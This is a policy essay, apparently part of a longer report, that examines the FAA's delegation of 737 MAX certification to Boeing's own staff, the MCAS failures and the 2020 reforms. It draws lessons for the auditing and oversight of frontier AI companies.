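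Delegation also restricted communication between Boeing's engineers and the FAA's. A Boeing unit member with a technical question had to try to resolve it inside the company first. Unit members could contact the FAA directly only to understand a method of compliance that the agency had already documented, and they had to give the company a summary of the conversation afterwards. The reviewers thought these procedures might discourage unit members from raising concerns, and they also reported signs of undue pressure on unit members.

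The FAA first analyzed MCAS in detail in January 2019, more than two months after the Lion Air crash. According to The Columbian, several certification engineers said this was the first time anyone had shown them a full picture of the system. They concluded in a draft report that an independent reviewer could not have understood from Boeing's safety assessment how MCAS worked or how it might interact with other systems. FAA managers were still reviewing the draft when the Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed in March. They never finalized it because they considered it "overtaken by events".

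### Which plans the FAA kept

The FAA at first kept 58 of the 93 certification plans (62%) and delegated the other 35 to Boeing's unit. It also kept 67 of the 129 plans for certification flight tests (52%) and left the other 62 to Boeing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review gives a similar starting figure, with about 40% of certification plans delegated. It observed that letting a company's unit accept certification plans did not seem to be a widespread practice at the FAA.

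The Special Committee called the FAA's later delegation of more plans to Boeing typical of a large project and attributed it to the agency's growing confidence in the design and the test programme. Neither the committee nor the Joint Authorities Technical Review gave a final count, though the latter wrote that the FAA had delegated "a high percentage" of approvals and findings. The Columbian, describing the Inspector General's timeline, reported that by the end the FAA had given Boeing all the certification tasks for final approval.

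The FAA did some of the certification work itself, so "all" is too strong if taken literally. FAA pilots completed the agency's own certification flight tests in February 2017, an FAA board decided on the training, and the agency issued the amended type certificate in March. The newspaper's phrase more likely refers to final approval of the documents under the certification plans. The evidence indicates that Boeing's unit ended up with most or all of the plans, but it is not enough to give a more exact percentage.

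MCAS had no certification plan of its own, and the FAA reviewed it within the plans for the flight control system. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA at first kept responsibility for reviewing the system safety documents related to MCAS and later delegated it. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that the FAA had initially reserved the right to review MCAS itself, then handed final approval back to Boeing late in the process. Neither source gives a date, but the programme ran from 2012 to March 2017, so a late decision probably fell in 2016 or early 2017, after Boeing had begun to extend MCAS to low speeds.

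If so, the FAA gave up the final decision on MCAS after the software had become more powerful than some of the documents described. The agency was supposed to delegate according to risk, but its understanding of the risk was out of date.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that greater FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. It also believed that a fully informed FAA would probably have required a formal paper on the new use of the stabilizer, which would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator. These judgements depend on the FAA being fully informed. If the FAA had kept the safety assessment, its engineer would have started from the same incomplete documents as everyone else. The engineer could have asked Boeing for the missing details, but the FAA did so only in January 2019, after a crash prompted it to.

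### Where the 96% figure comes from

Many accounts of the crashes state that Boeing certified 96% of its own aircraft, and Brundage and colleagues repeat the figure in arguing for outside audits of AI companies. The figure seems to have spread from a July 2019 New York Times report, citing an unnamed FAA official, that by 2018 the FAA was letting Boeing certify 96% of its own work.

In that form, the figure describes Boeing's certification work in general, not the 737 MAX specifically, and it refers to 2018, the year after the FAA approved the 737 MAX 8. It is unclear from the official's statement whether the 96% refers to plans, findings, documents or hours of work, which could give very different percentages. One plan may contain many findings, and the FAA can keep a plan while a unit member recommends approval of the work inside it.

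If The Columbian is right about the end of the process, Boeing's share of final approvals for the 737 MAX was at least 96%. But the 96% figure does not itself establish this, and it measures something different from the 38% of plans that the FAA delegated at the outset.

Such a percentage also counts every item equally, so the approval of a redesigned seat and the approval of MCAS could each count once. The Joint Authorities Technical Review held that extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the FAA stays adequately involved and supervises the work. For MCAS, it found that the FAA knew too little and was too little involved to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work was adequate.

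## The case against certification by a company's own staff

The Joint Authorities Technical Review left open whether a manufacturer's employees should certify its products at all. Its chairman told the FAA that its recommendations did not address "the desirability of the ODA concept in general". Critics of delegation do address it, and their argument runs as follows:

1. A unit member depends on the company for a salary and a career.
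2. The company gains when certification is quick and cheap.
3. Managers therefore put pressure on unit members, whether or not they mean to.
4. Unit members under pressure do not tell the regulator things that it needs to know.
5. All this follows from who employs the unit members, so the conflict lies in the arrangement itself, and better managers or more honest engineers will not remove it.

Three unions representing FAA engineers, inspectors and other staff made much of this argument in February 2017, a month before the agency approved the 737 MAX. They objected to a reorganization that they expected to cut FAA engineers' involvement by 60%. They wrote that assuming a company with so much money at stake would always make the right findings "contradicts human nature". The unions had their own interest, since delegation takes work from their members. They also warned that the FAA was unlikely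 to find unsafe features by auditing a company's approvals afterwards, and no FAA audit found the fault in MCAS before the first crash.

Most of the evidence for the argument comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation that included about two dozen official interviews and an estimated 600,000 pages of records. The committee's announcement of the report, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), lists "Conflicted Representation" among five themes, alongside production pressure, faulty assumptions, concealment by Boeing and Boeing's influence over the FAA.

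Sam Graves of Missouri, the committee's senior Republican, called the report partisan and argued that Congress should act on the recommendations of aviation experts instead. His objection applies more to the report's conclusions than to its evidence, much of which is Boeing's own emails and presentations. But the majority's staff chose which of those documents to quote, and Boeing disputes their reading of at least one. They also examined only Boeing's ODA, so their evidence that delegation in general is at fault comes from one company.

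### Pay, careers and the price of delay

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure considered unit members' dependence on their employer an inherent conflict of interest. The lead administrator of Boeing's unit was also the vice president for safety, security and compliance in the company's airliner business.

The FAA already had reason to worry about this conflict. In December 2015, while Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, the company and the FAA signed a settlement of several enforcement cases. According to the committee, the FAA's investigations had found that people who should have represented the agency were representing Boeing instead. The settlement therefore stipulated that the top two people in Boeing's ODA "will not advocate" for the company. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that Boeing had not met some of its obligations under the settlement, and that the FAA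 had not used its power to seek up to $24 million in further penalties.

The FAA can end a unit member's authority to act for it, but it seldom does so, and the process can take years. In one case the agency had doubts about a designee's work in 1997 but did not stop renewing his designation until January 2001. He was an individual designee, not a member of a company's unit, but the committee described removals of designees in general as very rare.

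A former Boeing safety engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that engineers used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. "That check is no longer there," the engineer said. Boeing had also paid the DERs, who did the certifying under the older system, so the engineer was objecting that the FAA had lost its power over certifiers' careers while Boeing had kept its own.

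Boeing's interest in speed is easier to document. Airbus had launched a competing aircraft, the A320neo, and the managers of the 737 MAX programme kept a clock in their conference room that counted down to the aircraft's first power-up and first flight. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the programme, called the clock an "excitement generator" and told the committee's staff that one of the programme's mantras was "the value of a day". After the first flight, in 2016, Boeing rewarded the chief project engineer, Michael Teal, with restricted stock options for keeping to the schedule.

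Boeing's most specific incentive was its December 2011 agreement to cut the price of each 737 MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the 737 NG. Southwest later had firm orders for 200 aircraft and options on 191 more, so a simulator requirement would have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

Teal told the committee's staff that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective". In 2013 an engineer proposed a synthetic airspeed indicator, which computes the aircraft's speed as a check on the measured value. Managers rejected it because of its cost and because it might have led the FAA to require simulator training. Boeing also cut 2,000 hours from its planned regression tests of the 737 MAX's electronics. These tests check that changes have not broken existing functions.

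These facts show that Boeing gained from speed and from a particular decision by its regulator. But any manufacturer has similar incentives, even if only government engineers certify its products. The argument against delegation holds only if these incentives also affected the people making findings for the FAA.

### Evidence of undue pressure

In November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the 737 MAX, Boeing reported the results of an internal survey of its unit members. A whistleblower later gave the results to the committee. Of the unit members who responded, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it.

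The committee reported the first result inconsistently, writing that respondents "perceived" undue pressure, that they perceived "potential" undue pressure, and that they had "experienced" it. These claims differ, because an engineer can see that a manager could interfere without having faced any interference. The safest reading is that about two in five respondents saw a risk of undue pressure, and that an unknown share of them had faced it.

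Both percentages also leave out the unit members who did not answer. Those who had felt pressure may have been more eager than others to respond, or more afraid to. The unit served all of Boeing's airliner programmes, so the survey does not measure conditions on the 737 MAX alone. The 29% is still troubling, because the protections in the FAA's rules depend on unit members' willingness to report pressure. Teal and Leverkuhn both said they knew of the survey but did not consider undue pressure a significant issue.

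The Joint Authorities Technical Review reported signs of undue pressure in October 2019, almost a year before the committee finished. It suggested that the cause might be "conflicting priorities and an environment that does not support FAA requirements". It recommended that the FAA check whether unit members were making decisions without pressure and could speak to the agency's engineers without fear of punishment. Its agreement with the committee is useful because the reviewers had no part in the committee's political dispute.

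The FAA made a more direct accusation in August 2020, when it proposed penalties of $1.25 million against Boeing. It alleged that company managers had put undue pressure on unit members, or interfered with their work, at the South Carolina plant that assembled the 787. Boeing could contest these allegations, which concerned the manufacture of an aircraft whose design the FAA had approved in 2011. They show what the agency believed could happen inside Boeing's ODA, but not how its engineers assessed MCAS.

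In December 2021 the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Commerce Committee published the accounts of seven whistleblowers from the FAA and the aviation industry, who described undue pressure on engineers and weak supervision by the FAA. Whistleblowers come forward because something has gone wrong, so their accounts are evidence that pressure occurred but not of how common it was.

### What unit members knew and the FAA did not

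The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure identified four issues in the 737 MAX programme where it believed unit members had failed to represent the FAA's interests.

At an internal meeting in June 2013, Boeing staff worried about emphasizing MCAS as a new function, and a unit member agreed with the plan to present it as an addition to the speed trim system. The committee found no evidence that the unit member told the FAA the reasons for this. Boeing's lawyer replied in September 2020 that the team had simply agreed to go on using the name MCAS. The committee pointed out that the lawyer had left out the rest of the record, which said that the name was for internal use and that "externally we would communicate it is an addition to Speed Trim".

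In a simulator session in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. Between 2015 and 2018, the finding appeared in at least six internal documents setting out the requirements for MCAS, and at least four unit members knew of it. As far as the committee could discover, none of them told the FAA. Boeing confirmed that it had found no record of sharing these documents with the agency, and said it had not been required to share them.

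This is the most serious of the four episodes because the safety assessment assumed pilots would react in four seconds. The FAA's engineers could have questioned that assumption if they had known Boeing's pilot had taken more than twice as long.

In December 2015 a unit member asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS had worked against the pilot's efforts to trim the aircraft, a unit member raised concerns about repeated activation and false sensor readings. Boeing reviewed the concern about repeated activation, found "no real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments. Boeing colleagues, particularly the test pilots, discounted the concern about false readings. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, except that a pilot could fight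 MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim".

Members of Boeing's certification unit identified two of the factors in the crashes before the FAA approved the aircraft. They reported both factors to the people Boeing's procedures required them to consult, but no one told the FAA.

The fourth matter, a faulty cockpit alert, began after the FAA had approved the design. The 737 MAX was supposed to warn its pilots if the two angle-of-attack sensors differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. In July 2015 Boeing's supplier fixed a different fault in the display software, and the fix made the alert work only on aircraft with an optional cockpit gauge. Boeing tested the software but did not notice the problem. Fewer than 20% of the aircraft delivered before the first crash had the gauge.

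Boeing discovered the problem in August 2017, and a unit member agreed to postpone the fix until 2020, when Boeing planned to introduce a later model. Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. By the time of the Lion Air crash, it had delivered about 200 aircraft without a working alert, and the manual it supplied to Lion Air in August 2018 described the alert as if it worked.

Boeing maintains that it could properly wait because the missing alert did not make the aircraft less safe. The FAA's acting head agreed that safety rules did not require the alert. But he told the committee that once the alert was part of the approved design, it had to work on every 737 MAX Boeing produced. According to the committee, a working alert could also have warned the crew who flew the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed that a sensor might be faulty.

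The committee acknowledged that not all of these omissions broke FAA rules. Unit members had no specific duty to pass their concerns to the FAA, but the committee criticized them for taking too narrow a view of their role. FAA rules required them to determine whether a design complied, and several did so without mentioning dangers that they or their colleagues had seen.

### Did pressure cause the MCAS error?

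The committee had good evidence that some unit members perceived undue pressure and that some did not report what they knew. To conclude that delegation caused the error, a critic has to show that the pressure led members not to report, and the evidence for that is weak.

The June 2013 meeting comes closest to showing that commercial pressure swayed a unit member. Boeing staff wrote down a commercial motive, chose a description of MCAS that served it, and obtained a unit member's agreement. The Inspector General later found that the FAA had paid little attention to MCAS partly because of how Boeing had presented it. But the record shows only that the unit member agreed, not why. The member may have given in to pressure, or may have believed, as Boeing's engineers told the Joint Authorities Technical Review, that MCAS was not really new.

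The exchanges of 2015 and 2016 look even less like coercion. Unit members asked good questions, and colleagues who knew more about flying the aircraft reassured them. The committee described the concerns as "explained away", which is how engineers often settle a disagreement. Unit members who accepted the answers would have had no concern left to report.

Some of the evidence also suggests ignorance rather than concealment. In March 2016 Teal approved the redesign that made MCAS more powerful. He told the committee's staff that he did not know at the time that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had responded slowly in the simulator. If so, the engineer in charge could not have been pressing anyone to hide those facts. Hours after the approval, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The timing is suspicious,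 but the committee could not establish whether the two decisions were connected.

FAA employees, whom Boeing did not pay, made similar mistakes. The agency's test pilots knew about the redesign and did not tell their colleagues. The committee also reported that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own specialists in Boeing's favour, in disputes over rudder cable protection on the 737 MAX and lightning protection on the 787.

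In a draft survey that the FAA commissioned, 56% of respondents in its aircraft certification service believed that external pressure, such as from industry, interfered with safety decisions. Only 25% of the staff invited across the FAA's aviation safety organization responded (1,814 people), and the question differed from Boeing's, so the 56% should not be compared with Boeing's 39%. The survey still shows that taking certifiers off the company's payroll would not be enough to protect them. Boeing could still complain to their managers, and one FAA employee said that industry people "just keep going up the chain until they get the answers they want".

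The argument is stronger without the claim that managers applied pressure. Employees of one company share training, assumptions and confidence in each other. A unit member who doubted MCAS therefore asked other Boeing employees, whose opinions he had reason to respect, and stopped when they were satisfied. On this account, the harm arose because no one outside Boeing heard the question. This fits the 2016 emails well and also explains why unit members who knew of a test result could regard it as already dealt with.

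This version supports a weaker conclusion, however. If the problem was that doubts stayed inside the company, the FAA could have reduced it by talking to unit members directly, as it had talked to Boeing's DERs. The committee's own proposals are consistent with this conclusion. In its chapter on delegation, the committee recommended better training for unit members, closer FAA supervision, quicker action against members who serve the company's interests, and direct ways for unit members to raise concerns with the agency.

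The committee thought that such a channel might have "dramatically improved" the FAA's oversight and the safety of the aircraft. That is plausible for the repeated activations, since a unit member had already put the concern in writing, but less certain for the simulator test, because the four unit members who knew of it would still have had to recognize its importance. Either way, the MCAS evidence is stronger against the form of delegation that Boeing and the FAA used, in which the company stood between its engineers and the regulator, than against company-employed certifiers in general.

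### The argument in writing on AI

Most writers on AI governance have adopted the stronger conclusion. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield cited the 737 MAX as a warning about leaving a regulator's work to the company it regulates. They proposed that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy their services. Governments would set the results these regulators had to achieve and could withdraw the licences of those that failed.

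Clark and Hadfield's proposal moves the assessor outside the company, but the company still chooses and pays the assessor. That gives the private regulator the reason to be lenient that Stein and colleagues describe. They rely on government supervision of private regulators to counter this. The FAA was supposed to protect the integrity of Boeing's unit members in the same way, so the 737 MAX is a warning about Clark and Hadfield's proposal too.

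*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) concludes that auditors of AI companies must be independent third parties, and cites the 737 MAX as one example. The paper gives a figure of 96%, but the House committee's report, which draws on the Inspector General's timeline, has a more exact count for this aircraft. The FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks (32%) to Boeing in 2013, and 79 of 91 (87%) by November 2016. The paper's 96% is similar in size and kind to another figure from the Inspector General, who reported that four US manufacturers together approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018.

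The lower figure does little harm to Brundage and colleagues' argument, since 87% is still most of the work. A bigger problem is that they attribute the failure to commercial pressure overriding safety concerns. The documents on MCAS show both commercial motives and safety concerns, but they seldom show the first overriding the second in a particular decision by a unit member. The 737 MAX better supports their argument on a narrower point. Employees who assess their own company's product may find a serious problem, raise it with colleagues and accept a mistaken reassurance, and an outsider who never learns of the exchange cannot correct the mistake.

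## The case for certification by insiders under supervision

Defenders of delegation worry more about a certifier who does not understand the aircraft than about one who works for its manufacturer. The Special Committee to review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process set out this view most fully in January 2020. Its five members had experience in airlines, the military, government and human factors (the study of how people work with machines). After six months of meetings, they agreed that delegation was "an appropriate and effective tool" for certifying aircraft. FAA officials had already rejected the term "self-certification" in Congress, and the committee rejected it too, because the FAA supervises the people who make findings on its behalf.

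### Knowledge of the product

Many FAA engineers have worked in industry, but the committee thought they could lose touch with new technology after joining the agency. Designees use that technology every day. According to the committee, experts at the FAA and in industry believed that a certification system staffed entirely by the agency would fall behind the companies it regulated.

The committee also thought unit members could act independently. An engineering unit member needs eight years of increasingly responsible experience, and the law treats members as distinct from their employer when they make findings. The committee said designees regard the appointment as an honour and guard it strictly. Companies must also shield the unit from commercial pressure, for example with an online tool for reporting problems anonymously. The committee conceded that commercial priorities could still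 conflict with safety and called for "constant vigilance".

Boeing's engineers plausibly know more about Boeing's aircraft than the FAA's engineers do. But the committee did not compare the two groups' findings, so its report does not show that insiders' findings are more accurate. Delegation may also widen the gap in knowledge that it is supposed to fill. The committee observed that the growth of ODAs had turned some FAA engineers and inspectors from technical specialists into managers of systems. An engineer who seldom makes findings gets less practice at judging them.

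### Time for what is new or critical

The workload argument is also about safety, because FAA engineers have more time for unfamiliar technology and for aircraft already in service when designees handle routine approvals. The FAA gave this reason when it expanded the use of designees, and Congress told it to delegate more in 2012 and again in 2018.

Two weeks after the second crash, Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting head, told senators that the agency would need 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion a year to do the work of manufacturers' employees itself, according to the Associated Press' *FAA Defends Its Reliance on Aircraft Makers to Certify Jets* (2019). He also said that European regulators, whose system has a different legal structure, relied on manufacturers' employees more than the FAA did, according to Roll Call's *FAA administrator defends decisions on Boeing 737 MAX* (2019).

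Elwell's estimate seems high, since it exceeds the number of private designees nationwide, many of whom may have done FAA work only part-time. It is also an estimate for ending delegation entirely, whereas the FAA could take back only the most critical findings, which would require far fewer people.

A commentator for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepted that a public body could not afford to second-guess every design decision, and argued that it would always ask for more safety than the public would pay for, because it faces scrutiny only after something goes wrong. But the commentator thought that delegation makes regulation affordable partly by weakening it, and that consumers therefore believe the government checks more than it does. This defence is less comfortable than the FAA's because it treats reduced scrutiny as one reason delegation is cheap.

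Congress had heard the main objection long before the 737 MAX. In 1973 Representative Jack Brooks complained that "the regulated are regulating themselves". The head of the FAA replied that the agency needed the private sector's technical abilities. The chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, said the problems it had seen generally came from how the FAA delegated the work rather than from delegation itself. The Special Committee took much the same position in 2020.

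### The safety record

The committee's broadest evidence was the safety record of American airlines. Deaths fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in fiscal year 1996 to 0.6 in 2019, while the FAA expanded delegation. The committee attributed the fall to technology, training, procedures and oversight, and called the certification system a significant contributor.

The figures show that delegation is compatible with a very good safety record, but they cannot show how much delegation contributed. Older testimony published by the Department of Transportation gives an average of 4.2 deaths per 100 million passengers for 2004 to 2006. Most of the decline therefore came before Boeing moved to an ODA in 2009, under older forms of delegation. According to the testimony, the jet engine was the greatest single improvement, and guidance systems for landing in poor visibility and pressurized aircraft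 that fly above most weather also helped.

Pilots emphasize their own training. Ambrosi, president of the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), testified that airline accidents had killed about 1,100 passengers in the 20 years before a 2010 safety law, and that the fatality rate had since fallen by 99.8%. In ALPA's *Prioritize Aviation Safety* (2023), he recalled flying for a regional airline with new hires who had only 250 to 500 hours of experience. The union has an interest in defending the law, but its explanation is at least as direct as the committee's.

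The rate of 0.6 deaths per 100 million passengers also omits the two 737 MAX crashes that led to the committee's appointment. Both happened in the 2019 fiscal year, but they involved foreign airlines. With about a billion passengers a year, the rate corresponds to about six deaths, whereas the crashes killed 346 people. The committee noted that most American-designed aircraft are registered abroad, so the domestic record is an incomplete measure of how well the FAA certifies designs.

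A fatal accident in the United States does not necessarily reflect on certification. In January 2025 an airliner and a military helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people, and the FAA responded by restricting helicopters, according to AVweb's *Bedford Discusses ‘State of American Aviation’ in House Hearing*.

### The committee's reading of the 737 MAX

The Special Committee concluded that Boeing and the FAA had made good-faith efforts to comply with the rules, and that the FAA had acted appropriately in deciding which parts of the work to keep for itself. It saw the main weaknesses as the assumptions and omissions that the rules allowed both sides to make.

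Manufacturers design for an "average pilot" who takes the right action at the right time. The committee thought several of Boeing's assumptions about pilots might no longer hold, because training and skills vary between countries. Some foreign regulators based their pilot training on reports that the FAA's Flight Standardization Board had written for American airlines. The committee proposed including operating requirements in the type certificate so that they would accompany the aircraft abroad.

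The committee also found that communication was sometimes fragmented. Boeing and the FAA completed many detailed safety assessments, but the rules did not require anyone to assess the risk of operating the aircraft as a whole, and no one presented such an assessment to managers. The rules also did not require tests of MCAS that combined a mechanical failure with a human error.

If this reading is right, the certifier's employer mattered less than the guidance that every certifier used. A government engineer using the same guidance might have accepted the same four-second reaction time. The House committee later found that several unit members knew of a simulator test that contradicted the four-second assumption. The Special Committee did not discuss this test. Outdated guidance explains why Boeing could make the assumption, but not why the FAA never learned of the test.

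The experts also told the committee that a new type certificate would not have helped, which fits its reading. Aviation Week's *FAA Certification Needs Tweaks, Not Overhaul, Special Committee Says* explained that the faulty assumptions came with MCAS, not with the aircraft's status as a derivative, so Boeing could have made them in a new design too. If Boeing had allowed for crew errors, it would have rated the failure of a single sensor as more serious and would probably have had to change the design.

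The committee added that amended certificates let manufacturers introduce safer features without designing a new aircraft, and that Airbus had amended the certificate for its A320 family 43 times. It still wanted the FAA to examine how changed parts interact with the rest of the aircraft and how changes accumulate. These points don't directly concern delegation, because the FAA can delegate findings for both new and amended certificates.

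### Recommendations and their limits

The committee warned that dismantling delegation could endanger the safety already achieved, and recommended that the FAA keep the system. It said the FAA and industry should work together to address concerns about undue pressure. It also said that FAA staff who supervise organizations should learn to judge whether a whole system works, which is a different skill from supervising individual designees. Finally, it wanted clearer guidance on direct contact between FAA specialists and unit members.

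Its recommendations outside the chapter on delegation address the MCAS error more closely. They include:

- analysing human error for every safety-critical function that a change affects;
- testing several failures together, with pilots who resemble the people who will fly the aircraft;
- giving airlines a summary of the safety assessment's assumptions, and requiring them to check these in service;
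- requiring manufacturers to run a safety management system, a formal process for finding and reducing hazards that airlines already had to have.

These measures would help both government and Boeing engineers, which supports the committee's view that much of the problem lay outside delegation.

The committee's claim that delegation was "well controlled" was less convincing. In 2015 the Transportation Department's Inspector General had reported that the FAA lacked an effective staffing model for supervising ODAs and did not base its supervision on risk. The committee summarized that audit in an appendix and urged the FAA to act on it. Roll Call reported that the FAA planned to revise its supervision by the end of July 2019, more than two years after it had approved the 737 MAX.

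The committee's method also limited what it could learn about pressure. Co-chair Lee Moak said the committee had no specific examples of undue pressure and acknowledged that it had no mandate to investigate. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had reported signs of such pressure three months earlier. The committee believed its collaborative approach had encouraged people to speak freely. This may be true of engineering disagreements, but an employee afraid of a manager is unlikely to say so in a meeting between the committee and a large panel of Boeing staff. Moak's lack of examples is therefore weak evidence that there was no pressure.

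Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, made a similar criticism the day after the report came out. In a letter that the committee published as *Cantwell to Chao*, she objected that the report "defends a system that is in clear need of improvement" and pointed out that it had not addressed messages in which Boeing employees discussed minimizing pilot training. Sam Graves, who later dismissed the House committee's report as partisan, praised the Special Committee's report as an "unbiased, expert review", according to Ripon Advance.

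MCAS is the most serious problem for the committee's case. Delegation was supposed to free the FAA's time for systems like this one, which was new to the 737 and could move the aircraft's nose without a pilot's command. Yet the FAA understood MCAS poorly and eventually delegated its approval. The committee was reassured that the FAA did so only after several years of review. But under the FAA's order, the value of the agency's involvement depends on how much it trusts the designee, and a good record on earlier projects is little evidence of how a designee will handle an unfamiliar system.

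FAA engineers could also concentrate on a critical feature only if they knew it was critical. The committee acknowledged that regulations did not require manufacturers to tell the FAA their design assumptions, although it believed that they conveyed the critical ones in practice. Boeing did not do so for MCAS. According to testimony published by the Department of Transportation, the FAA "makes all key decisions" on a new project, but it can do so only if it knows which decisions are key. The expertise and workload arguments are therefore good reasons to use insiders for routine findings, but they do not justify letting the company decide what to tell the regulator.

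Bedford, the FAA's current head, told a House committee in December 2025 that he had confidence in the agency's oversight of Boeing. He also said that safety required a willingness to re-examine "historic certification structures".

### An internal audit function for AI companies

AI developers have no equivalent of the FAA's supervision, but some researchers propose that their boards take on part of that role. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team inside the company could check its safety work and report to the board of directors. Companies have used internal audit since the 1930s, and it is now standard in banks and listed companies. Schuett proposed it for AI developers in 2024. Many leading developers have since signed a European Union code of practice that requires them to assign responsibility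 for assessing how they manage systemic risk, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body.

Internal auditors in this sense differ from the staff who audit a model's alignment. An alignment auditor investigates the model, whereas an internal auditor would check whether the company's safety tests are sound and whether it follows its own rules for releasing a model. The head of the function, the chief audit executive, would rank the company's risks and propose a plan, which the board would approve. In an illustrative plan, auditors spend 100 days on the company's tests of whether a model could help with cyberattacks. They study the method and the results, and they interview the people who ran the tests. Gomez and colleagues distinguish three levels of audit:

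| Level | What the auditors check | How quickly the result goes out of date | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests reflect the model's real behaviour and safeguards block harmful answers | Quickly | Whether the company can keep the model from being stolen |
| Systems | Access controls, monitoring and the response to incidents | More slowly | How dangerous the model is |
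| Governance | Who decides on a release, and whether the board receives the right information | Most slowly | Whether the technical safeguards work |

Gomez and colleagues would protect auditors' independence by separating them from the product and safety teams, and from incentives tied to a model's development or release. Staff who moved to internal audit from a technical team would have to wait before auditing controls they had helped to design. Boeing's arrangement was weaker, since the lead administrator of its certification unit was also a company vice president. But a board also has an interest in the company's revenue, and an internal auditor whom it ignored would have no regulator to back them.

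Gomez and colleagues prefer a mixed team, in which a chief audit executive employed by the company brings in outside specialists. Employees could examine the most sensitive material without taking it outside the company, and the outsiders would add skills and credibility. Gomez and colleagues cite METR's review of Anthropic's assessment of sabotage risk in 2025. METR relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed questions and did not inspect most of the underlying sensitive evidence.

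Their analysis draws on auditing standards and experience in other industries, and they did not test the proposal at an AI company. They acknowledge that outsiders may regard a purely internal team as "marking one's own homework", so they present internal audit as a complement to external evaluations. They also acknowledge that auditors without access to technical information could give little or no assurance about the model itself. Auditors who relied on documents could also miss what happens in practice, as at the credit agency Equifax, which had written security policies but did not fix known weaknesses before its 2017 data breach.

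The pace of AI releases is another constraint. Companies in most industries audit their high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major AI releases at about 110 days. Auditors could complete a rapid review in six to eight weeks, but it would provide only limited assurance, and frequent audits would take safety staff away from their own work. Software could check some controls continuously, but someone would have to audit the software.

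Gomez and colleagues mention the 737 MAX as a case where Boeing had documented procedures but systematically failed to follow them. One of their two sources is an FAA page about a 2024 incident involving a later model, the 737-9. Their description only partly fits the certification of MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had let some certification documents go out of date, but the Special Committee and the Inspector General both concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. An internal auditor who checked only whether staff had followed procedures might therefore have approved the work. The auditor would also have had to ask whether the procedures brought the right information to the people making the decision. The auditors Gomez and colleagues propose would ask this kind of question, because they would assess how well a control is designed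 as well as whether it operates.

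## Whether the reforms since 2020 protect Boeing's in-house certifiers

In December 2020, a month after the FAA let the 737 MAX fly again, Congress kept delegation but changed its rules to try to protect the people who do the work. Boeing still employs its unit members, so the years since have tested whether a regulator can secure someone's independence inside a company.

Most of the evidence from that test comes from Boeing's factories. Much less is available on design approval, the process that failed with MCAS.

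### What the 2020 Act changed

Boeing used to choose its own unit members, largely without FAA review. Since January 2022, the U.S. Congress' *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* (2020) has required companies that design aircraft or engines to apply to the FAA for each new member. The FAA has 30 days to accept or reject the candidate and cannot delegate this decision back to the company. It can withdraw its approval at any time, and the member can appeal only within the agency. The act also required the FAA to check whether existing members at makers of large airliners met new minimum qualifications.

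This restores some of the FAA's power over certifiers' careers. In 2019, a former Boeing engineer had regretted the loss of that power. But the company still decides whom to nominate. It may never nominate an engineer whom managers consider difficult, and the FAA would not know.

The Act also made it unlawful for a supervisor at a manufacturer of large aircraft to interfere with a unit member's work for the FAA. The ban remains in the U.S. Code, under *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members*. The definition of interference covers "blatant or egregious statements or behavior", such as harassment or threats, that a reasonable person would see as an attempt to influence the member improperly. It also covers giving a member company duties that conflict with the certification work. Supervisors who break the ban face a civil penalty for each violation,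 and the FAA can still act against the company.

The definition fits a manager who threatens an engineer, but it is harder to apply to a small pay rise or a slow promotion, which a manager can explain in other ways. The ban also covers only supervisors, although a colleague with a delivery to make can pressure a unit member too.

A member who experiences interference must report it to an office that the company designates. That office investigates and sends the FAA the results, along with any action the company took. Boeing is therefore still the first to investigate its own managers.

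Members can also talk to FAA staff. Neither the company nor the FAA may now stop them from doing so, whereas Boeing's procedures largely did during the 737 MAX programme. The FAA must assign advisers to the members who make findings at manufacturers of large airliners and their engines. These advisers stay in contact with the members and monitor their work, much as the FAA's advisers did for DERs.

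Advisers could matter more than the ban, because an engineer may mention a doubt to someone they know long before making a formal complaint. How well this works depends on how many unit members each adviser is assigned. Boeing's unit of more than 1,000 people has been many times larger than the FAA office that supervises it. Congress authorized $27 million a year from 2021 to 2023 for the FAA to recruit and keep certification specialists.

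### Critical systems and disclosure

The provision closest to the MCAS case covers any feature of a large airliner whose failure, alone or combined with other failures, could be hazardous or catastrophic. The FAA may not delegate findings of compliance or the review of a safety assessment for such a feature until it has validated the underlying assumptions about human behaviour. Boeing's analysis of MCAS used the failure limit for a hazardous condition, so the FAA would probably have had to examine the assumed four-second reaction time before handing the assessment to Boeing's unit.

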